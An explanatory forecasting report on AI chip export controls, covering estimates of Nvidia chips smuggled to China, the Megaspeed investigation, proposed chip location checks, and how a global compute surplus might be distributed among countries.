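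So far Malaysia has mostly complied. Its trade minister told operators to follow US rules or not operate in the country, and asked Washington what the rules required. A former deputy minister wants South-East Asian countries to negotiate together. If Malaysian data centres stay empty after February, the government will have more reason to resist, and operators will have more reason to consider Chinese chips that don't need a US licence.

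## Estimate how many chips reach restricted buyers illegally

Some chips reach China despite the export rules, usually after a legal sale to a company in another country, which passes them on through brokers. Analysts have to infer the number of smuggled chips from court cases, dealers' offers, customs records and prices. Their estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was mostly legal until the US rule of November 2026.

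### Scaling up from known cases

For Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), researchers collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and news investigations. These cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of that computing capacity. One involves servers from the US company Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore. To get from known cases to a total:

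- chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that becomes known

Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of the chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres. It then subtracts about 20 per cent for inaccurate reports. At the midpoints of these ranges, that leaves about 153,000 H100e. The total is about 610,000 if a quarter of all smuggling becomes known, 1.5 million if a tenth does, and 190,000 if four-fifths does. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

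The share of smuggled chips that becomes known is mostly a guess. Epoch AI based its median of 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A fixed share also causes errors when enforcement changes. If investigators catch twice as many smugglers, the estimate doubles even if no more chips were smuggled. In November 2026 the US government said it had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Some of those cases may reflect more effort by investigators.

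Even the strongest case leaves a wide range for how much hardware was smuggled. FDD (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Super Micro, including a co-founder, for allegedly conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese customers. The indictment doesn't name the company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, though it also alleges that brokers diverted most of what the defendants ordered.

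### Counting dealers

Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers advertise them and reporters can count the dealers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, based its estimate for 2024 partly on such evidence, and Epoch AI adapted the method:

- chips smuggled = number of dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of smuggling that goes through dealers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 smuggled chips a year. The geometric midpoints are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips each. If 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through dealers, these midpoints imply a total of about 143,000 smuggled chips. Using the low ends of both ranges gives under 10,000, and using the high ends gives over 2 million.

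This method overstates the flow if several dealers advertise the same chips, or offer chips they don't have. It understates the flow if large companies arrange their own imports, because those deals never reach the open market.

### Customs records and billing addresses

When chips travel through a third country, that country's export records may not match the destination country's import records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The Super Micro servers cost about $17,700 per H100e, based on Epoch AI's figures. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100e. If the importers declared black-market prices 50 per cent higher, the gap would represent about 120,000.

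Legal trade can also produce a gap. Importing countries often include freight and insurance in the value when exporting countries don't, and the two may treat goods passing through a free-trade zone differently. The category can also include ordinary servers. But the method misses chips that smugglers declare as something else. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million that the shippers had declared as electric components (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). If that shipment had got through under the same label, neither country would have recorded it as servers.

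A jump in one country's imports is weaker evidence of smuggling than a mismatch. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, and buyers had reason to hurry before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

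Billing addresses are even easier to misread. Suppose a company's Singapore office buys $10 billion of servers and has the manufacturer send $9.5 billion of them straight to the United States. Anyone comparing Singapore's bills with its imports would think that $9.5 billion of servers had gone missing. Comparing one company's purchases with the hardware at its sites works better, although chips in transit or storage can still look missing.

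Counting only documented shipments gives a very low estimate. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4 per cent of the Malaysian trade gap. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

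### What a price premium can tell us

In July 2025 the Financial Times found Chinese distributors selling racks of Nvidia's B200 chips for about $500,000, 50 per cent above the US price, according to Finansavisen's *Smugles for milliarder* (2025). The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally in three months. Reuters could not verify the report (Singh, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*, 2025).

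The premium shows that some Chinese buyers couldn't get enough chips legally, but not how many they bought. If the elasticity of demand is 1, a 50 per cent premium is consistent with sales of 200,000 chips if buyers would take 300,000 at the US price, or 20,000 if they would take only 30,000.

### The published estimates

CNAS (2023) expected very little smuggling that year, probably hundreds of chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* built on that work to estimate the total for 2024 and 2025. The ranges in the table are 90 per cent intervals, and those for CNAS and ChinaTalk are as Epoch AI reports them.

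| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100e | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100e | 189,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

A forecaster should not average these rows, because they cover different periods and units and share evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took several assumptions from CNAS, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The Malaysian trade gap can't simply be added either, because some of those servers may already be in Epoch AI's list of cases.

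Epoch AI's own total shows another problem with averaging. Its estimate from known cases has a median of 530,000 H100e, and its estimate from dealers has a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, which is above the midpoint of 615,000 even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the lower estimate. This happened because Epoch AI averaged simulated values rather than medians, and both simulations include some very high totals. Averaging also narrowed the range, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. They aren't fully independent, because both methods use some of the same cases.

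A forecaster can compare smuggled compute with the compute that China imported legally or made itself, which was about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's figures. The median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e would be about 35 per cent of the combined total, with a range of 19 to 57 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent of world AI compute without smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate would raise that to over 8 per cent.

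The Institute for Progress figures imply that about 370,000 H100e will have been smuggled by the end of 2026. That is well below Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025, but within its range.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legally sold chips with the same H100e. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides support only for authorised products and that building data centres with smuggled products is inefficient.

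### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed grew out of a Singapore unit that the Chinese gaming company 7Road set up in 2023. US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. US and Singaporean officials later inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang.

In October 2025 Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, summarised a New York Times investigation that put Megaspeed's spending on Nvidia chips at roughly $2 billion. That figure covers all the chips it bought, whether or not they reached China. Bloomberg later reported that the company had imports of at least $4.6 billion, including at least 136,000 GPUs, up to November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. Epoch AI values the missing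 50,000 at about $1.7 billion.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 Nvidia said its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Singapore's police opened a separate investigation that month. The article also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer and lent it money through subsidiaries. Alibaba could have used many of the chips remotely, so having Chinese customers is not by itself evidence of smuggling.

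In November 2026 the US Justice and Commerce Departments publicly confirmed their investigation of Megaspeed but announced no charges. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for eight months after June 2025. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission. Malaysia is checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips. Its trade ministry says such exports have required a permit since July 2025 and that it never gave Speedmatrix one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

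On 23 November the US government filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need licences to sell to them, which officials will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that the listing would do little because it leaves out a special provision for foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says another rule already covers advanced chips made abroad, so the listing should still block them.

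By early December, the evidence showed very large purchases and an unexplained gap in Nvidia's count, but not where the missing chips were. The simple calculation from known cases gives a total of about 430,000 H100e if none of those chips reached China and 790,000 if all of them did.

### Blackwell chips in Shanghai

In late November 2026 Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Loan filings showed that a Chinese company offered a GB300 rack, which holds 72 chips, as collateral for 96 million yuan. A second company described a server with the earlier GB200 and 32 servers with H200s. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site.

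Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that made the rack, checked the serial number and said on 30 November that it had legally shipped the rack as a sample to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had obtained the export permits and a promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Gigabyte has asked the customer, which it did not name, to explain.

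Jensen Huang once claimed that these racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. The discovery is strong evidence against that, but it provides little evidence of how many chips are smuggled in total. The GB300 rack is worth about 180 H100e, and the 32 H200 servers add 256 if they held eight chips each. Together they make up less than 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's median. However, the filings list only hardware that borrowers used as collateral, and local media say the site could hold up to 800,000 servers.

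One of the companies at the site also received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs document listed it as storage chassis at about $264,000 each, which is far too expensive for storage equipment but plausible for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips. The shipment had the product code for servers, so it could be part of the Malaysian gap in trade statistics even though its description looks false.

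### Would a surplus increase smuggling?

In its 2023 work, CNAS expected diversion to become easier as more chips spread around the world. A surplus would add to this by making chips cheaper and leaving more owners with hardware they want to sell. But smugglers also need a buyer who will pay enough:

- profit per smuggled chip = price in China − price elsewhere − cost of smuggling

The cost includes transport, brokers and the risk of losing the chips or going to prison. Suppose it is $12,000 per chip and a surplus cuts the price outside China by 40 per cent:

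| | Price elsewhere | Price in China | Premium | Smuggler's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surplus | $40,000 | $60,000 | 50% | $8,000 |
| Chinese price unchanged | $24,000 | $60,000 | 150% | $24,000 |
| Chinese price also falls 40% | $24,000 | $36,000 | 50% | $0 |
| Chinese price halves | $24,000 | $30,000 | 25% | −$6,000 |

The third row has the same percentage premium as the first but no profit, because the cost of smuggling hasn't fallen with the price of the chip. A forecaster should therefore track the premium in dollars.

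Chip prices in China depend partly on what buyers can get legally. Finansavisen reports that demand for smuggled top-end chips fell somewhat when the United States agreed to license the H20 in July 2025. China then restricted H20 purchases, and Epoch AI is unsure whether smuggling recovered.

In late 2026, China's legal imports, domestic production and rentals abroad were all limited. If chips become cheaper elsewhere in 2027 while those limits remain, smuggling will probably become more profitable. Large legal shipments of H200s would make it less profitable, and a steep rise in prosecutions might too.

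When rents fall, an owner also loses less income by giving up a chip. An H200 rented for 7,000 hours a year brings in $35,000 at $5 an hour, but only about $13,000 at the earlier full-cost price of $1.88. At the lower rent, a small neocloud with debts and no tenants would find an illegal offer much harder to refuse.

Smuggling could not absorb much of a global surplus. If smuggled compute doubled from the 480,000 H100e estimated for 2025 to 960,000 H100e, it would equal 1.5 per cent of the 62 million H100e that the faster growth trend implies for sales in 2027. But that amount could match the 0.6 to 1.1 million H100e that Huawei and Cambricon might make together in 2026. Smuggled compute can also grow even if the number of smuggled chips does not, because chips are becoming more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025. The same number of B300s would supply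 700,000 H100e, 46 per cent more than its estimate of smuggled compute for that year.

### Checking where chips are

A location check could find diverted chips after delivery. A trusted computer sends a coded message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the computer measures the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,700 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip between them would take at least 37 milliseconds.

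The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring advanced chips to support location checks before they could be exported, and requiring exporters to report chips they learned had been diverted. Location checks could have shown how many of the 50,000 uncatalogued chips in the Megaspeed case were still in Malaysia. They would also give analysts a better basis for estimating how much smuggling goes undetected.

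The main practical objection is false alarms. A slow network can delay the reply from a chip that hasn't been smuggled, and chips in storage or under repair can't reply at all. If 3 million exported chips were subject to checks and 5 per cent failed to reply, officials would have 150,000 to investigate, more than half the number Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025. Officials could start with large groups of unresponsive chips, but they might miss small lots.

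Opponents can also argue that any built-in check gives hackers another target. Foreign customers may fear that the US government will later use the check to monitor their work or switch off their chips, and some might buy from Huawei instead. A check that measures only distance doesn't need access to customers' data or the power to disable a chip, but customers would have to trust that the maker had built it that way. Older chips might need software updates to run the check, and smugglers have no reason to install them.

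CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes controlling the supply chain instead, with certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital shipping documents. These measures would not require changes to the chips and would make false customs declarations harder, but they mainly protect the first sale and delivery. Gigabyte says it shipped the Shanghai rack legally and received a promise that it would not be resold, so the diversion probably happened later, when a location check would have had a better chance of revealing it. Neither approach would show that a customer in China was using a chip located legally in Malaysia.

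## Forecast which countries receive the surplus

A forecast that surplus compute will "go to" a country has to specify whether that country will house, own or use the chips, because countries rank differently on each.

### Who has AI compute now

Customs and production data suggest that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. The US share of new compute was between 60 and 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data.

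Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Chinese companies held a far smaller share, even counting smuggled chips.

Nobody publishes a full ranking of countries by use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a large system's location does not show who uses it, since many are available over the cloud. China would probably rank higher by use than by ownership. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds.

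Researchers at the University of Oxford counted the cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) run by nine large American, Chinese and European cloud providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. To compare location with control, the next table combines ITPro's figures for where those regions are with the figures for who runs them in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

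| Cloud regions with AI chips | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located there | 26 | 22 | 84 |
| Run by companies based there | 87 | 39 | 6 |

US companies must therefore run at least 61 of these regions outside the United States, and Chinese companies at least 17 outside China. The European Union hosts 27, but European providers run only six in total, so foreign companies run at least 21 of the EU's regions.

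*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier version of this map by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, divides the world into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud chips for AI at all. ITPro reports that 24 countries have training hardware and nine have only the weaker chips used for running models. Brazil is the only South American country on the map, and South Africa is the only African one.

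OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the method behind these maps, explains that it records which types of chip a region offers but not how many. This is an important limit for forecasting, because a region with a few hundred old GPUs counts the same as one with 100,000 new ones. The maps also omit private clusters, such as those Meta builds for itself.

Hosting a data centre doesn't give a government full control over it either. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public reports of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 per cent of the value, so the US share could be from 48 to 84 per cent. Their data end in 2024, before many of the largest AI projects.

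The US government can claim legal authority over American operators wherever they work, which gives it some influence over chips that have already left the country. The host government can also claim authority, because the data centre is on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where a company is headquartered and where it operates across the whole supply chain, and warn that neither is enough to establish government control.

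### Renting across borders

The quickest way for a surplus to reach another country is for owners to cut their rental prices. Suppose a university without a data centre wants to rent 64 H200s for 30 days. It would pay about $230,000 at $5 per chip-hour, or about $87,000 at the illustrative full-cost price of $1.88. It would need an internet connection and a means of payment, but no power supply, import licence or technicians.

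Distance matters for some uses, because a signal takes at least 100 milliseconds to reach a data centre 10,000 kilometres away and return. That delay makes no difference to a month-long training job, but people would notice it in a spoken conversation. Data-protection laws may also require hospitals or public bodies to keep their records in their own country. The November rule now limits how much compute Chinese companies can rent outside the United States.

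American cloud companies can also put surplus chips in their existing data centres abroad. The November rule exempts them from the new licences for South-East Asia and Brazil if the supplier reports the shipments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least double the US price of electricity to open a year sooner. Carnegie ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive locations.

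That calculation depends on compute earning more than it costs. If rents fell to the full-cost price, opening early would bring no extra profit, and there would be little reason to pay double for power. Foreign sites therefore gain most when chips pile up because American buildings lack electricity, as in late 2026. They would gain much less from a surplus of installed chips, which would leave machines idle in the United States too.

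### What governments buy

Several governments want data centres on their own soil and are prepared to pay for them or help private investors to do so. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of at least a gigawatt in six countries:

| Country | Announced capacity |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW |
| India | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 4 GW |
| Canada | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW |
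| Brazil | 2.5 GW |

If developers built all of this and filled it with B300s, which need about 0.84 kilowatts per H100e including overheads, it would hold 28 million H100e, more than the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But these are only announcements, and Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together hold only about 11 per cent of the world's compute by the end of the decade.

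The Gulf states have money and energy, but they depend on American permission to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. With overheads, 35,000 of these chips draw about 74 megawatts, or 1.5 per cent of the capacity announced for the Emirates. They also face the risk of war. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

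India has put more emphasis on subsidising use. In 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission offered researchers and start-ups access to about 38,000 GPUs, mostly through private providers, for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The European Commission's April 2025 plan was for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all five were built and used only B300s, they would total about 1.25 million H100e.

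Public budgets are usually fixed in money, so a 30 per cent fall in chip prices would let a government buy 43 per cent more chips. But governments buy slowly, and a tender written during a shortage may not produce an order until prices have recovered. The tender will also often specify new hardware, so it would not create demand for old chips.

Cheap rentals would also make it harder to justify buying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that countries behind the technological frontier may do better to adopt AI quickly than to pursue independence in it. If foreign compute costs half as much as a national data centre, a government has to decide whether control over the hardware is worth paying twice as much. It may be if the government fears being cut off, and the November rule has shown how quickly access can change.

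### Used servers travel better than used racks

An eight-chip H200 server needs about 11 kilowatts, including cooling, which usually comes from fans. Two people with a lift can install it in any data centre that has enough power and cold air for each rack. A dealer can also sell servers one at a time, so a small company can afford to buy one.

Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks are much harder to resell. Each is very heavy and needs about 150 kilowatts including overheads, so the buyer must have a strong floor, a high-capacity power feed, and pumps and pipes for liquid coolant. The buyer can't easily split the rack, because its chips exchange data through switches and cables built into it. Moving one means draining it, protecting the connections and finding technicians who can restart it. The rack that turned up in Shanghai shows that this is possible, but as racks replace single servers, a smaller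 share of any surplus will suit the ordinary second-hand market.

Export rules cover used chips as well as new ones, and buyers may get no warranty. Buyers also need enough work to keep the machine busy. Suppose a used H200, with its share of the server, costs $10,000. The buyer borrows at 18 per cent over three years, pays 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and has the same other running costs as in the earlier H200 example. Owning the chip then costs about $8,200 a year. If the same chip rents for $1.50 an hour in a foreign cloud, buying is cheaper only if the buyer uses it more than about 5,400 hours a year, or 62 per cent of the time. Most universities and small companies would do better to rent.

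### American and Chinese export drives

A July 2025 executive order required the US Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and security, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans and guarantees. The program is meant to get other countries to build on American technology instead of Chinese. The packages must still comply with export rules.

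A surplus would make this policy much easier to defend at home. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) argued that the shortage gave the United States more leverage and more reason to make sure each chip went to its most valuable use. In a surplus, the government would have less reason to hold chips back from friendly countries, but it would also have less leverage because buyers could wait for a better offer.

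China has much less hardware to export. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. If Huawei and Cambricon exported 5 per cent of their likely 2026 output, they would ship 30,000 to 55,000 H100e. The US authorisation for G42 alone allows up to 87,500.

Buyers of Chinese chips also face legal risk. US guidance from May 2025 warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Chinese companies still have a foothold in some countries that American ones have neglected. Richardson and colleagues found that Chinese companies accounted for all the investment they could link to an American or Chinese operator in eight countries, while US companies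 accounted for all of it in 26. The Chinese projects were concentrated in South Asia and Africa, including Ghana and Zambia. If Nvidia chips become cheap to rent, Huawei will find it harder to win customers even in these countries, except among buyers who can't get American chips or don't trust the supply to last.

### What a country needs to receive chips

Four limits determine how much hardware a country can take:

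- chips received = the smallest of (what its powered buildings can hold, what buyers can finance, what licences allow, what users will pay for)

Skilled operators matter as well, because they determine how many hours a chip actually works. The earlier illustrative full-cost price of an H200 was $1.88 an hour, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, interest of 10 per cent and 7,000 hours sold a year. Changing one input at a time gives:

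| Change | Full-cost price per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $1.88 |
| Electricity at 20 cents | $2.09 |
| Interest at 18 per cent | $2.22 |
| 5,000 hours sold | $2.64 |

Expensive electricity matters less than costly loans, frequent breakdowns or a lack of local customers. A chip would be better placed in a country with expensive power and plenty of demand than in one with cheap power and all three of those problems. Carnegie also treats energy costs as secondary, although its main concern is how soon a site can open.

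Few countries meet every condition. Malaysia has powered buildings and experienced operators, but it now needs US licences for many purchases and must replace Chinese tenants. It also lacks basic records. Its trade minister told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The Gulf states have finance and energy but limited licences and fewer local users. Western Europe has users, finance and easier access to licences, but faces long waits for grid connections. Most of Africa is short of several of these, so people there are more likely to get cheaper rentals than hardware.

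### Could the richest buyers take it all?

American developers could probably use a lot of cheap compute, because their researchers can nearly always think of more experiments to run. Hyperscalers can pay in cash, don't need an export licence to use chips at home and already have staff to run them. The US share of new compute has risen, as one would expect if the richest buyers outbid everyone else.

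However, that happened during a shortage. In a surplus, some of the richest buyers might be selling, as SpaceX was in November. Rich buyers would still buy more at a lower price, but so would customers who couldn't afford the old price.

After the fibre boom, foreign companies bought undersea networks for a fraction of what they had cost, and the cables stayed in place. Compute could also change owners without moving. An Indian or Saudi investor might buy a bankrupt American neocloud and leave its chips in Texas, which would change the ranking of countries by ownership but not by location. The US government can block foreign takeovers on security grounds, so investors from friendly countries would have the best chance of buying.

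### Dividing up one million H100e

This example uses invented demand and capacity figures. Suppliers have 1 million H100e of unsold new chips, or 400,000 B300s, which would need about 0.84 gigawatts. At the old price, US buyers would have bought 5.4 million H100e that quarter, slightly more than the 2026 average implied by the faster sales trend and a 78 per cent US share.

1. Suppliers cut the price by 10 per cent. If the elasticity of demand is 1, US buyers take 5.4 ÷ 0.9 = 6.0 million H100e, which uses up 600,000 of the surplus. Suppliers serve them first.
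2. Suppliers offer the other 400,000 abroad. Each region takes the smallest of what its buyers want, what licences allow and what its powered buildings can hold.
3. If any chips are left, suppliers cut the price again until US buyers take them.

Buyers in Brazil and South-East Asia's four newly controlled countries want 250,000 H100e: 150,000 to serve Chinese companies, 60,000 for American cloud companies' own sites and 40,000 for other local customers. Under the November rule, the American companies get all they want, the other local customers get licences for half of what they want, and the Chinese companies get nothing. With or without the rule, licences limit the Gulf states to 100,000 and China can't buy B300s directly. The table is in thousands of H100e.

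| Destination | Wanted | Powered space | Received with the rule | Received without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Japan and South Korea | 150 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Gulf states | 150 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Four South-East Asian countries and Brazil | 250 | 150 | 80 | 150 |
| Other countries | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total abroad** | **610** | **500** | **330** | **400** |
| United States | | | 670 | 600 |

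The rule moves 70,000 H100e, or 7 per cent of the surplus, from South-East Asia and Brazil to the United States. Suppliers have to cut the price by 11 per cent instead of 10 to sell them there. The rule has a somewhat larger effect on who uses the chips. If the three groups of buyers would otherwise share the 150,000 in proportion to what they want, it reduces the number used by Chinese companies from 90,000 to zero.

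The forecast depends most on the price elasticity of US demand, which nobody has measured well. If it is 1.5, US buyers take 924,000 H100e after the 10 per cent price cut and leave 76,000 for everyone else, with or without the rule. If it is 0.5, they take 292,000 after the same cut. Other countries can take at most about 330,000 under the rule, because they lack licences and powered space, so the price has to fall by about 21 per cent before US buyers absorb the rest. Lowering the elasticity from 1.5 to 0.5 therefore moves about 250,000 H100e from the United States to other countries, over three times as much as removing the rule does.

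The example may overstate other countries' share, since they receive 33 per cent of the surplus under the rule but received only 22 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. It also assumes that the US has enough powered space. If American buildings could take only 300,000 more H100e, most of the remainder would sit in warehouses, because the other regions are already close to their limits.

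The result is very different if the surplus consists of chips installed in US data centres. The chips stay in the country, and foreign customers can rent them without needing powered space of their own. Chinese companies can rent them too, because the rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States. Foreign customers would use about 45 per cent of the surplus if they wanted to rent the same amounts as before, apart from the 60,000 for American companies' sites, and if owners shared the chips in proportion to demand.

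### What a late recipient can do with older chips

A country that receives H100s in 2028 can do more with each of them than their first owner could in 2023, because software keeps improving. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this in two steps. Hardware price performance converts spending into compute, and algorithmic efficiency converts compute into a model's performance:

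- performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

Here f_h is the amount of compute a given sum buys, and f_a is the performance developers can get from that compute. Both improve over time. One result is an "access effect", in which a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

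In image recognition, the compute needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If that rate applied to a recipient's work, 1,000 old H100s could do as much after three years as 16,000 could at the start. The recipient might not get the full benefit, because leading developers now keep many of their methods secret. Old chips also have less memory, which limits the size of the models they can run.

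The same improvements help the leaders, which Pilz and colleagues call the "performance effect". Suppose a leading developer starts with 100,000 H100s and the recipient has 1,000. At the rates Pilz and colleagues cite, the leader's spending and the compute that each dollar buys both double every two years. After three years the leader has about eight times as much compute, while the recipient still has 1,000 chips. Both have better software, but the gap in compute has grown from 100-fold to about 800-fold.

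How much this gap matters depends on the task. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software could already recognise handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger computer adds almost nothing. Once older chips can transcribe speech or sort documents well enough, a late recipient loses little. In trading or cyber defence, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a small lead can matter a lot. Recipients can also run models that others have released instead of training their own, and then they mainly need enough chips to serve their users.

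Pilz and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities spread in the same way. Large developers usually discover them first, and others can reproduce them later at lower cost, so governments have limited time to prepare defences. A surplus would shorten that time, but perhaps not by much. If hardware price performance doubles every two years and algorithmic efficiency every nine months, the cost of a given result halves about every six and a half months. A surplus that halved rents would therefore let a developer with a fixed budget afford a training run only about half a year sooner.
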